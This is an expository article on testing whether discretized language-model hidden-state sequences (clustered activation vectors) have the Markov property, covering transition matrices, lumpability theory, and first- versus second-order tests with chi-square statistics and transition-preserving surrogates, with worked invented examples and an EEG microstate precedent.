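# Testing the Markov property of discretized language model hidden-state sequences

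## From activation vectors to a transition matrix

A sequence of states is a Markov chain if the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. In the last few years, researchers have used Markov chains to summarise the internal activity of large language models. They record a model's activation vectors as it writes, sort them into a handful of groups, and tabulate how often one group follows another. The resulting table is small enough to read at a glance, and researchers use it to describe how models reason, compare good answers with bad ones, and look for signs of trouble. But the table fully describes the sequence only if the sequence has the Markov property. Researchers can test this with data from a given model, though several studies have simply assumed it.

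### Activation vectors

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for that token, called an activation vector (or, in many papers, a hidden state). *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an early framework for this kind of analysis, reports that Meta's Llama-7b has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers for a single token.

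Researchers typically pick one layer, split the response into sentences or numbered steps, and keep only one vector per piece. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) justify working with sentences by measuring how far the vector moves. They found that jumps between tokens were mostly small, noisy, and reflective of syntax, while jumps between sentences were orders of magnitude larger.

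There is no standard way to get one vector from a whole sentence. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses the vector at the sentence's last token. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the vectors of all the sentence's tokens at layer 15 of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which gives 2,880 numbers per sentence. The two methods could easily put the same sentence in different groups.

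### From vectors to cluster states

Before grouping the vectors, researchers usually reduce their dimensionality, commonly with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most. Okcu and colleagues reduced 2,880 dimensions to 100 this way and kept about 78% of the variance.

The most popular grouping method is k-means. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm places that many centres at randomly chosen data points. It then assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats these two steps until little changes. A vector's final label is its cluster state, and the sequence of cluster states over one model response is a trace. *Information-Theoretical Analysis of EEG Microstate Sequences in Python* (von Wegner and Laufs, 2018) uses a variant of k-means on recordings of the brain's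 electrical activity, a field where researchers have studied these questions for longer.

A Gaussian mixture treats each group as a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and width, so it can assign a vector to a different group than k-means does. Suppose one group has its centre at 0, another has its centre at 10, and a vector sits at 4. K-means puts the vector in the first group because that centre is nearer. If the first cloud is narrow (standard deviation 1) and the second is wide (standard deviation 5), a mixture with equal weights puts the vector in the second group.

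Song and colleagues also try a grid, which cuts each dimension into equal intervals and makes every cell a state. The number of states grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Just three dimensions with ten intervals each give 1,000 states and a transition matrix with a million entries.

Okcu and colleagues settled on k-means with 12 clusters, but k-means will divide even a smooth cloud of vectors into 12 parts. They also tried HDBSCAN, an algorithm that forms a group only where vectors crowd together, and it left 77.1% of the sentences outside any group. A cluster state may therefore be a slice of a continuum rather than a distinct mode of the model. The clusters also matched poorly with the sentences' functions, such as reading the map or solving the problem. The agreement was 0.131, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, which is a good reason to refer to the clusters by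 number, as Okcu and colleagues do.

All of these methods label a vector from that vector alone. A hidden Markov model treats the observations as the output of an unobserved Markov chain and infers that chain's states, called latent states, from the whole trace at once. If a vector lies on the border between two groups and its neighbours in time clearly belong to one of them, the model will tend to place it in that group too. Harrasse and colleagues use a variant in which each latent state also has its own rule for how the next vector follows from the current one. Their labels therefore depend on later sentences as well as earlier ones. Because the fitting procedure assumes a first-order chain, a check of the Markov property on these labels is less independent than the same check on k-means labels.

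### Counting transitions

Suppose that a model writes a response of 12 sentences, and that clustering with three groups gives this invented trace:

A A B B C B B C B B C C

It contains 11 transitions. In the table below, rows are current states and columns are next states. Each cell shows the count, followed by its share of the row in brackets.

| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (0.50) | 1 (0.50) | 0 (0) |
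| B | 0 (0) | 3 (0.50) | 3 (0.50) |
| C | 0 (0) | 2 (0.67) | 1 (0.33) |

The shares form the transition matrix. In practice, researchers add up counts from many traces. They should count transitions only within a trace, so that the end of one response and the start of the next are never counted as a transition. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) follows this rule and also adds a small constant to every count. Without the constant, a move from A to C would have zero probability in the matrix because none occurred among the 11 transitions.

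### Order, and constancy over time

A sequence has the Markov property if, given the current state, the next state is independent of all earlier ones:

P(next | current, all earlier states) = P(next | current)

The order of a model is how many of the most recent states it uses to predict the next one. An order-zero model predicts from overall state frequencies alone. An order-one model is the ordinary Markov chain, and its transition matrix has one row per state. An order-two model uses the current state and the one before it, so its matrix needs a row for every ordered pair of states, which means 25 rows with five clusters and 144 with 12.

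The invented trace shows what a first-order matrix can miss. The matrix gives B equal chances of being followed by B or C, but in the trace, the next state depends on the state before B. When that state was also B, the next state was C all three times, and when it was A or C, the next state was B all three times. State B therefore always lasts exactly two steps. The matrix doesn't show this pattern because it averages the two cases together.

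Using a single matrix also assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout a trace, an assumption people often confuse with the first. Suppose a model repeats state A with probability 0.9 in the first half of a response and 0.1 in the second. The next state might still depend only on the current one at each step, in which case the Markov property holds. But if the visits to A divide evenly between the halves, the pooled matrix will show 0.5, which is wrong for both. Such changes are a realistic concern because responses have beginnings and ends.

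### Measuring uncertainty and memory in nats

Three quantities turn these ideas into numbers. All use natural logarithms, and their unit is the nat.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is minus the sum of p × ln p. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.325 nats, since its result is easier to guess.

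Log loss measures how well a model predicts the next state. It is the average, over all transitions, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the state that came next, so lower is better. If a second response, not used to build the matrix above, gives the trace A B B C B, the matrix assigns its four transitions probabilities of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.67, for a held-out log loss of 0.621 nats per transition. An order-zero model, which uses only the overall shares of the states in the first trace, scores 0.795, so knowing the current state reduced the loss by about 0.17 nats per transition. The comparison uses held-out data because a model with more rows can always fit its own data at least as well.

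Conditional mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another once a third is known. Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis (2015), in *Markov chain order estimation with parametric significance tests of conditional mutual information*, use it to find the order of a chain. For a test of order one against order two, the quantity is

H(next | current) − H(next | current, previous)

where H is the average entropy that remains once the states after the bar are known. If the chain is first-order, the true value is zero. The invented trace contains ten runs of three consecutive states. Over those ten, the current state alone leaves an average of 0.607 nats of uncertainty about the next. Adding the previous state cuts this to 0.191, because the uncertainty after B vanishes. The difference is 0.416 nats, which is large. Ten triples are of course far too few to prove anything, and estimates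 from small samples tend to come out above zero even when the true value is zero.

### A study that runs the whole pipeline

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, go through all of these steps with real models. Chain-of-thought is the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. They gave three small models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, questions in mathematics, fact-finding and common sense, and split each response at markers such as "Step 1:". In one question, the model has to say what Cameron will want to do next after taking a plane because he thought it would be faster than driving. Llama's response has four steps: analysing the situation, considering the options, evaluating them and settling on finding a hotel. This gives four cluster states and only three transitions.

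For each step, Yu and colleagues compress the last-layer vector of every token to 128 numbers and multiply these vectors together to form a 128-by-128 Gram matrix, which also includes the matrices of all earlier steps. They keep its 64 largest eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the token vectors extend along their main directions but not what those directions are. K-means then sorts the steps into five clusters, and counting the transitions between clusters gives a five-by-five matrix, which they treat as a first-order Markov chain.

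To check the matrix, they used it to simulate traces of ten steps, starting from a common first cluster and drawing each next state at random from the current state's row. They then compared each cluster's average position in the simulated and real traces. In seven of nine model-dataset pairs, the five clusters came in the same order in both. A random ordering would match only once in 120 tries, so the matrix clearly captures something about the direction in which responses travel. The positions match less well. For Llama on SocialIQA, the set of questions about everyday situations that includes the Cameron example, the latest cluster's average position is step 6.47 in real responses and 3.88 in simulated ones.

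I don't want to overstate what this check could show. 

Both a first-order chain and a sequence with a long memory can move from early clusters to late ones, so agreement in the ordering does not distinguish them. Yu and colleagues report no comparison with a second-order model. *How Hard Does It Think?* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the clustering with seven clusters and again assumes a first-order chain.

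### What people want from the matrix

*PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) gives good examples of what people infer from a transition matrix. A second language model labels each step as setup, computation, verification or final answer. The states are these labels rather than clusters, but the arithmetic is the same.

The transition matrix also gives a measure of persistence. A computation step leads to another computation step with probability 0.715, which implies runs of about 3.5 steps on average. That average is fairly reliable, but the spread of run lengths depends on whether the process remembers states before the current one. In the invented trace, B repeats with probability 0.5, and the matrix correctly implies an average run of two steps. A first-order chain with that matrix would also leave B after a single step half the time and stay for four or more steps one time in eight, but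 neither happens in the trace.

The transition matrix can also be used to calculate the expected time to reach a goal. Chang and colleagues estimate that reaching a final answer takes about 22 steps from any other category. This calculation applies the one-step probabilities repeatedly, so errors in them compound. For example, the chance of moving from verification to a final answer is 0.124. If a model is less likely to finish on its fifth round of checking than on its first, 0.124 is wrong for both rounds. Solving for the waiting times from the printed matrix gives 13 to 15 steps instead of 22, presumably because the published figures average over models and datasets whose waiting times differ widely.

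They also find that failed responses go from verification back to computation less often than correct ones, by 5.9 percentage points. This difference in frequencies requires no assumption about memory. The further claim that failed responses get trapped in loops of checking concerns many steps in a row, so memory matters again.

Song and colleagues want to detect abnormal behaviour, such as made-up answers or responses to adversarial inputs. A natural signal is a low-probability transition. Suppose the model behind the invented trace now produces three Bs in a row, which has never happened before. The first-order matrix gives the last step a probability of 0.5, so the step doesn't look abnormal. A detector built on the matrix can still be useful, but it will miss anomalies like this.

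Other researchers want to make forecasts. Carson and Reisizadeh hope to predict when a model's reasoning will fail, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits chains to the recorded steps of AI agents to estimate how reliably they finish their tasks. These forecasts depend on the Markov property more than anything else described here, so *Measuring the Unmeasurable* requires an order test, among other checks, before anyone uses the fitted chain. Harrasse and colleagues also state the Markov assumption and test it. Chang and colleagues compared orders too, and a second-order model scored best on BIC, which rewards fit and penalizes each extra parameter. They nonetheless publish their waiting times and long-run shares alongside a first-order matrix.

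## Why clustering usually breaks the Markov property

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model's whole context, the text that currently fits in its context window, as the state. The model picks each token using only this context. Adding the token produces the next context, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. The probabilities for the next context therefore depend only on the current one, so the contexts form an exact first-order Markov chain.

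A large language model has too many states, or possible contexts, for anyone to estimate its transition matrix by counting. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, there are 14 possible contexts, and Zekri and colleagues could write out the whole matrix for a toy model of that size. For OpenAI's GPT-3, they estimate about 10^9632 nonzero entries, compared with 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text. A context also grows with every token until the window is full, so a response that fits in the window never visits the same state twice.

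Replacing contexts with clusters reduces this enormous chain to a handful of states. The model maps the context to an activation vector, and the clustering algorithm then assigns that vector to a cluster. Either step can discard information that affects what comes next.

### What one activation vector leaves out

A model can look up information it stored for earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention, so the activation vector at the current position is only part of what determines the next steps. Suppose a prompt gives the password "heron" and asks the model to repeat it after solving a long problem. The model doesn't need to carry the password in its vectors while it works, because it can look back at the prompt at the end. If the password had been "falcon", the vectors in the middle of the response might have been nearly identical, but the ending would have been different.

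Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trace this to how models are trained. Models learn to predict the next token, and because attention gives them access to the whole past, they don't have to gather everything relevant into one vector. They add a second training goal, in which a small network must predict the model's next final-layer vector from the current vector and the next token. Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model meets both goals perfectly, each vector is a belief state, meaning that it contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future.

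The vectors of such a model would form a Markov chain, because the current vector gives the probabilities for the next token, and the vector and token together determine the next vector. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adopts the same training goal for the same reason. The vectors of ordinary models are not guaranteed to form a Markov chain. Okcu and colleagues cluster the average of the vectors over all the tokens in a sentence, which could lose information from the individual vectors even if those vectors formed a Markov chain.

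How much a vector summarizes in practice seems to depend on the text. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial sequences. In one set of experiments, each sequence came from one of many Markov chains, and the model had to infer which one. If the model's vectors summarize the context compactly, they should depend on little more than the identity of the chain and the last *k* tokens, where *k* is the chain's order.

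That is roughly what Yan and colleagues found. For chains of order ten, the chain's identity and the current token left 90% of the variance in a middle layer's vectors unexplained, but the chain's identity and the last ten tokens left only 8% unexplained. Across the orders they tried, one to ten, a window of the right length left between 2% and 18% unexplained.

The result was very different for nested brackets. Yan and colleagues took strings of 20 correctly nested brackets and scattered each string among random tokens. The bracket that matches a closing one may be far back, so no fixed window of recent tokens is enough. A running count of open brackets could still be a compact summary. But knowing this count left 58% to 84% of the variance in the hidden-state vectors unexplained, depending on the layer, while knowing every bracket so far left only about 3%, so the vectors had kept the whole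 bracket history. Given the final layer's vectors, a simple classifier could identify the first seven brackets, out of 35 possible sequences, with 98.6% accuracy.

A vector that keeps the whole history is harder to cluster without breaking the Markov property. After ten brackets there are 252 possible histories, so 12 clusters would have to merge 21 histories each on average, and different histories allow different continuations. Program code and proofs with cases inside cases contain nesting like this. However, the models had only six layers and used artificial data, and Yan and colleagues leave open which kinds of natural text allow a compact summary.

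### The condition for merging states

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a model's vectors did form a Markov chain. Clustering would still merge many different vectors into one state. Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, worked out when merging the states of a Markov chain leaves a Markov chain, a property they named lumpability. As *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates their theorem, the condition is that for every pair of groups i and j,

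P(next state is in group j | current state is x) is the same for every x in group i

All members of a group must have the same total probability of moving to each other group, but they can divide that probability differently among the other group's members.

Kemeny and Snell's example is the weather in the Land of Oz, where each day is nice, rainy or snowy. A nice day is never followed by another one, and rain and snow are equally likely to come next. After a rainy or snowy day, the same weather returns with probability 1/2, and each of the other two kinds has probability 1/4. Suppose we merge rain and snow into "bad weather". Rainy and snowy days both have a 1/4 chance of being followed by a nice day, so the merged sequence is a Markov chain. Rain tends to follow rain, but that doesn't matter because rain and snow now count as the same state.

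Nothing in k-means favors groups like this. It groups vectors by distance, whereas lumpability depends on where the sequence goes next. Two vectors may agree in almost every direction but differ in the one that determines the next step. If hidden states vary little along that direction, principal component analysis may even discard it before clustering.

### A merged state with unlimited memory

A small invented chain shows what happens when the condition fails. It has three states, A1, A2 and B:

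| From | to A1 | to A2 | to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For example, A1 could stand for sentences in a long calculation and A2 for quick remarks about it. Their vectors are similar, so k-means puts both into one cluster state, A. The observed trace contains only As and Bs.

When the chain enters A, it is equally likely to be in A1 or A2, so the chance that B comes next is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. If it stays in A instead, it is now probably in A1, which tends to repeat. The probability of having entered A1 and stayed is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and for A2 it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The odds are therefore four to one in favour of A1, and the chance that B comes next falls to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

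Each further step in A multiplies the odds of A1 by four:

| Steps so far in A | Chance of being in A1 | Chance that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.235 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 0.209 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.202 |

After n steps in A, the chance of B is

0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 4^(n−1))

This probability approaches 0.2 but never reaches it. A model of order k uses only the last k steps, so it gives the same prediction whether a run of As began exactly k steps ago or earlier. The true probabilities differ slightly between the two cases, so no finite order is exact for the merged sequence, even though the underlying chain is first-order.

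A researcher who counted transitions in a very long trace would get this first-order matrix:

| From | to A | to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

The 0.32 comes from the long-run shares. The chain spends 20/33 of its time in A1, 5/33 in A2 and 8/33 in B, so its time within A is 80% in A1 and 20% in A2, which happens to be the same mix as after two steps. *A Sufficient Condition for a Unique Invariant Distribution* (Geiger, 2016) explains that, of all first-order chains, the one with a matrix built from long-run shares has the smallest relative entropy rate from the true sequence. This means that its predictions have the smallest excess log loss per step over the true probabilities.

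The matrix also gives the exact long-run shares of A and B, so comparing those shares with the data would not reveal a problem. But it sets the chance of leaving A at 0.32 on every step, which is too low when the chain has just entered A and too high from the third step on.

### Merging that works from some starting points

The chain above loses the Markov property because each extra step in A makes A1 more likely. If the history never revealed anything about which member the chain was in, merging could work even with unequal chances of leaving. Kemeny and Snell give an example with three states:

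| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 0 |

Merging states 2 and 3 violates the lumpability condition, because state 2 never leads directly to state 1, while state 3 leads there with probability 7/8. But a chain that enters the merged group from state 1 is twice as likely to land in state 3 as in state 2, and these odds stay the same at every step it remains in the group. The chance of moving to state 1 is therefore always 2/3 × 7/8 = 7/12, so the merged sequence is still a Markov chain.

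This depends on how the chain starts. If it starts in state 3 and then remains in the group, it must be in state 2, and its chance of moving to state 1 on the next step is zero instead of 7/12. *Software in the natural world* (2024) gives the standard definitions. A chain is strongly lumpable if the merged sequence is a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities, for every starting distribution, and weakly lumpable if the merged sequence is a Markov chain for at least one. The Land of Oz chain is strongly lumpable because even knowing the exact kind of bad weather wouldn't improve the forecast. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) uses the name "exact lumping" for the case where knowing the exact state would improve the forecast but the history doesn't help identify it.

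Kemeny and Snell prove that weak lumpability implies strong lumpability for any regular chain that is reversible, meaning that it looks statistically the same when run backwards. The A1/A2 chain is reversible, so no choice of starting point would make its clustered sequence Markov. A language model's contexts aren't reversible, because they only get longer until the window is full, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the model's clusters are weakly lumpable without being strongly lumpable.

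The mix of contexts inside each cluster is very unlikely to be the same after every possible history. The starting distribution is also a problem. Kemeny and Snell show that if the cluster sequence is Markov for at least one starting distribution, it is Markov for the long-run distribution. But the chain of contexts reaches its long-run distribution only after the window has filled, and most responses end well before then, so this result doesn't ensure that their cluster sequences are Markov.

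### Why there is usually no finite order

Mathematicians call a merged sequence a function of a Markov chain, because each label is a function of the underlying state. They have studied such sequences since the 1950s. *Markov property for a function of a Markov chain* (Gurvits and Ledoux, 2005) proves that, for a given way of merging, the transition matrices that preserve the Markov property are "nowhere dense" among all transition matrices. This means that arbitrarily close to any matrix there is a small region of matrices for which the merged sequence is not Markov. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (Geiger and Temmel, 2012) notes that the result also covers merged chains of higher order.

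Clustering usually breaks the Markov property because a finite order requires certain probabilities, or ratios of probabilities, to be exactly equal. In the Land of Oz weather example, changing the chance of a nice day after rain from 0.25 to 0.26 destroys lumpability. There is no reason to expect a trained network's probabilities to satisfy such exact equalities.

Geiger and Temmel also give an example that works like A1 and A2. Two members of a group can each repeat, but they have different chances of repeating and of leaving. A long run of the group's label could come from either member, and the odds between them keep changing with the length of the run, so the merged sequence has no finite Markov order. Clusters of sentences seem very likely to fit this description, because they often last for several steps and contain varied sentences that are unlikely to all have the same chance of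 leading elsewhere.

### When merging is harmless

Merging states preserves the Markov property when the states in each group are interchangeable. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* gives a version of this condition based on symmetry. Swapping rain and snow everywhere in the Land of Oz leaves the transition matrix unchanged, so merging them preserves the Markov property. Something similar might hold approximately for sentences that differ only in a name or a number, as long as that difference doesn't affect what the model does next.

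In other cases merging creates memory, but only a limited amount. Geiger and Temmel give a four-state chain in which states 1 and 2 form one group and states 3 and 4 form another:

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

States 1 and 2 form one group, which the chain never leaves directly from state 1 but leaves from state 2 with probability 0.5. When the chain has just arrived from the other group, it is in state 2 with probability 0.2, so its chance of leaving on the next step is 0.1. If it stays, it is next in state 2 with probability 0.4, whichever of the two states it came from, so its chance of leaving rises to 0.2. The chance remains 0.2 for the rest of the visit. Given the current label, the previous label is therefore the only earlier one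 that helps predict the next label, and a second-order model is exact.

The merged sequence can also have finite order when many transitions have zero probability. If the chain can move from any given group to only one state in each group, the last two labels determine the exact state, so the merged sequence has order at most two. Geiger and Temmel report that a model of English-style letter pairs had this property for a suitable choice of groups.

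The transition matrix for the chain of contexts is also mostly zeros, since each context can lead only to contexts that add one token to it. But with a dozen clusters, each cluster contains a vast number of contexts, so two labels can't identify a specific context.

More often, merging breaks the Markov property only slightly. In the A1/A2 chain, the odds quadruple with every step, so the distant past soon has almost no effect, and a fifth-order model is never off by more than 0.002. Merging states that are more alike does less damage. If A1 and A2 led to B with probabilities 0.30 and 0.34, instead of 0.2 and 0.8, the probability of B would start at 0.32 and never fall below 0.30. The merged sequence would still have no finite order, but the first-order matrix would give a probability of about 0.319, always within 0.02 of the true value.

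## Testing first order against second order from transition counts

Clustered traces are very unlikely to be exactly Markov, but the departure may be tiny or undetectable in the available data. The classical test checks whether the state before the current one helps predict the next. Anderson and Goodman (1957), in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*, derived tests of one order against another for repeated observations of the same chain, which suit a collection of many responses from one language model. Billingsley (1961), in *Statistical Methods in Markov Chains*, surveyed the methods for a single long sequence.

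### The test step by step

The first step is to count triples, or runs of three consecutive states. Let n(k, j, i) be the number of triples with state k first, j second and i third. Then n(k, j) is the number that start with k followed by j, n(j, i) is the number that end with j followed by i, and n(j) is the number with j in the middle.

The second step is to fit both models. When the current state is j and the previous one is k, they give the next state i these probabilities:

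First order: n(j, i) / n(j)

Second order: n(k, j, i) / n(k, j)

If the chain is really first-order, the two should differ only by chance. The third step is to measure how much they differ overall. The likelihood-ratio statistic, usually written G, is

G = 2 × Σ n(k, j, i) × ln(second-order probability / first-order probability)

where the sum runs over every kind of triple that occurs. G is never negative, because the second-order model always fits its own data at least as well.

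G is conditional mutual information in different units. The average of the logarithm over all N triples is the first-order model's log loss on its own data minus the second-order model's. For fitted models these losses are the entropies H(next | current) and H(next | current, previous), and their difference is the estimated conditional mutual information between the next and previous states given the current one. Therefore

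G = 2 × N × estimated conditional mutual information

The chi-square version of the test compares counts instead. If the chain is first-order, the expected number of triples k, j, i is n(k, j) × n(j, i) / n(j). The statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over all triples, and in large samples it is close to G.

The last step is to compare the statistic with the distribution it would have if the chain were first-order, which is chi-square in large samples. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one from that distribution. Researchers usually reject the first-order model if the p-value is below 0.05.

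Like transitions, triples must be counted within each trace. Suppose a model writes 100 responses of 12 sentences each. The responses contain 1,000 triples, but joining them end to end would add 198 that no response produced. If responses tend to end in one cluster state and begin in another, these false triples could look like memory. Brain researchers have the same problem when they cut noisy stretches out of a recording. In *A Quantitative Comparison of Two Methods for Higher-Order EEG Microstate Syntax Analysis*, von Wegner, Hermann and colleagues (2026) split each recording at the cuts and kept only the longest unbroken piece.

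### The test on a merged chain

In the A1/A2/B chain from the previous section, k-means merges two states with different chances of leaving into one cluster state, A. In 1,000 triples from this chain, about 243 would have B in the middle, and all of those would read A B A. The other 757 would have A in the middle, with these typical counts:

| Previous state | Next is A | Next is B |
|---|---|---|
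| A | 394 | 121 |
| B | 121 | 121 |

The first-order model gives B a probability of 242/757, or 0.32, in both rows. The second-order model gives B a probability of 0.235 when the previous state was A and 0.5 when it was B. The conditional mutual information is about 0.026 nats per transition, so G is about 52. The chi-square statistic is about 53.

The reference distribution depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of extra free probabilities in the second-order model. With K states, a first-order matrix has K rows and a second-order one has K², and each row has K − 1 free entries. The difference in free entries is K(K − 1)², which is 36 for four states, 1,452 for 12 and 120,050 for 50.

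For two states the formula gives two degrees of freedom, but B never follows B here, so some triples can't occur. *Exact test for Markov order* (Pethel and Hahs, 2013) gives a rule for such cases. The degrees of freedom are the sum of (r − 1)(c − 1) over all current states, where r and c are the numbers of different previous and next states that occur with each current state. State A contributes (2 − 1)(2 − 1) = 1 and state B contributes 0, so the test has one degree of freedom.

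If the chain is first order, G has one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. It exceeds 51 less than once in a trillion times, so the test easily detects the merged states with 1,000 triples. With 75 triples, the same memory would give a G of about 3.9, near the 3.84 threshold, and the test would miss it roughly half the time.

### Why sparse counts are a problem

The chi-square distribution is a large-sample approximation, and it can be poor when many triples are rare. A common rule of thumb is that each cell should have an expected count of at least five. With 12 clusters there are 1,728 kinds of triple, so meeting this rule would take 8,640 observed triples if they were spread evenly, and more in practice because real traces are far from even. With 50 clusters there are 125,000 kinds of triple, and most would never appear in a realistic dataset.

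Pethel and Hahs measured how often the chi-square reference produces false alarms, using random four-state chains and 2,500 trials per setting. When they tested first order against second on chains that really were first-order, the false alarm rate should have been 5%. It was 5% with 50 observations but 9% with 400. The rate probably rose with more data because they made the transition probabilities very uneven, so longer sequences kept turning up new but rare triples. False alarms were much more common at higher orders. In tests of fourth order against fifth with 800 observations, the rate was 77% for chains that really were fourth-order.

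### Surrogates that keep the transition counts

A better reference comes from surrogate sequences, which are artificial sequences that satisfy the hypothesis under test and otherwise resemble the data as much as possible. To test the first-order model, the surrogates are the rearrangements of the trace that have exactly the same transition counts. Because these counts match, a first-order chain gives every rearrangement the same probability. If the observed trace has a larger G than nearly all of them, a first-order chain explains it poorly.

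The invented trace from the first section is short enough to do this by hand:

A A B B C B B C B B C C

Whittle's formula gives the number of rearrangements. The exits from each state form a list that can go in any order. State A has one exit to A and one to B, which allows two orders. B has three exits to B and three to C, which allows 20, and C has two to B and one to C, which allows three. That makes 2 × 20 × 3 = 120 combinations, but some get stuck before using every transition. A combination works only if the last exit from A leads to B and the last exit from B leads to C. Each condition holds in half of that state's orders, so a quarter of the combinations work, leaving 30 sequences. For larger problems, the formula finds this fraction with a determinant.

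In the invented trace, B always lasts exactly two steps. Only three of the 30 sequences have this property, and they are also the only ones with a G as large as the observed value, so the exact p-value is 3/30, or 0.10. For the chi-square test, G is 2 × 10 × 0.416 = 8.3. Only state B contributes degrees of freedom. It has three previous states and two next states, which gives (3 − 1)(2 − 1) = 2 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.016. At the usual threshold, the chi-square test would therefore reject the first-order model with data from 12 sentences, although the exact test would not.

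Longer traces have too many rearrangements to list, so Pethel and Hahs sample them. They build each surrogate one state at a time, choosing each next state with probability proportional to the number of ways to finish the sequence after it. For the invented trace, every rearrangement begins A A B. Of the 30, 18 continue with B and 12 with C, so the algorithm picks B with probability 0.6. This method makes every rearrangement equally likely and never produces a partial sequence that can't be completed.

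With these surrogates, Pethel and Hahs found a false alarm rate at or below about 5% at every order they tried. The test detected second-order memory in 98% of four-state chains with only 100 observations, although they had deliberately chosen chains with strong memory. They recommend at least 10,000 surrogates and suggest using entropy as the statistic, which avoids the need to calculate degrees of freedom.

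For language models, it is natural to make a surrogate of each trace separately and then add up the triple counts across traces. Very short traces contribute little. For example, a trace of four different states has no other arrangement with the same transitions, so it provides no evidence about memory in this test.

Researchers can also simulate surrogates from the fitted transition matrix, as von Wegner and Laufs do. This is simpler, but the simulated counts match the real ones only approximately.

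### Why a plain shuffle is not enough

A plain shuffle puts the states of a trace in random order, which preserves how often each state occurs but usually changes the transition counts. The invented trace has 13,860 distinct shuffles, and only 30 of them keep its transition counts. Shuffles therefore represent the order-zero hypothesis. If a trace looks different from its shuffles, we learn only that the order of its states matters, which would also be true of an ordinary first-order chain.

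*Whittle Surrogate* (Pethel, 2024), the published code for the exact test, includes a sequence of 30 zeros and ones that illustrates the difference. Two zeros in a row occur only once, and the test rejects order zero with a p-value of 0.0001. But the p-value for first order is 0.44. A researcher who used only shuffles might conclude, without evidence, that the sequence has memory beyond the current state.

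*Markov Chain Order estimation with Conditional Mutual Information* (Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis, 2013) uses shuffles for higher orders, comparing the conditional mutual information at each order with its values in shuffled sequences. This is a reasonable approximation because the true value is zero both in a shuffled sequence and in a chain of lower order, but the estimates can scatter around zero by different amounts in the two cases. In the A1/A2/B example, shuffles would contain consecutive Bs, which the chain never produces. These would raise the degrees of freedom from one to two and the 5% threshold from 3.84 to 5.99, so the test would miss some weak memory.

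### Why the size of the effect matters

G equals 2N times the conditional mutual information, so it grows in proportion to the amount of data whenever the sequence has any memory beyond the current state. With enough data, the test will reject the first-order model over differences too small to matter in practice.

In the milder chain at the end of the previous section, for example, A1 and A2 lead to B with probabilities 0.30 and 0.34, and the first-order matrix is always within 0.02 of the truth. The previous state adds only about 0.0000013 nats of information, too little to detect with 1,000 triples. With ten million triples, G would be around 26 and the p-value below one in a million, though the matrix would be just as accurate as before.

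A p-value should therefore always come with an estimate of the conditional mutual information, in nats per transition. The estimate needs a correction too, because chance alone makes it positive. For a first-order chain in a large sample, G averages about the same as its degrees of freedom. With 12 clusters and 10,000 triples, the estimate for such a chain would average roughly 1,452/20,000, or 0.073 nats, which is nearly three times the real memory in the A1/A2/B chain. Subtracting the average over the surrogates removes most of this bias.

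### A precedent from brain recordings

Brain researchers have applied these tests to very similar data. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity at many points on the scalp. Researchers cluster the patterns, usually into four groups called microstates, and often summarise the sequence of microstates with a transition matrix.

von Wegner, Tagliazucchi and Laufs (2017), in *Information-theoretical analysis of resting state EEG microstate sequences*, tested recordings of people at rest and found that none satisfied the Markov property of order zero, one or two. Their clustering method doesn't seem to be responsible. von Wegner, Knaut and Laufs (2018), in *EEG Microstate Sequences From Different Clustering Algorithms Are Information-Theoretically Invariant*, repeated the tests with five clustering algorithms on 20 people. All three orders failed for every person and every algorithm,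 even after a correction for the number of people tested.
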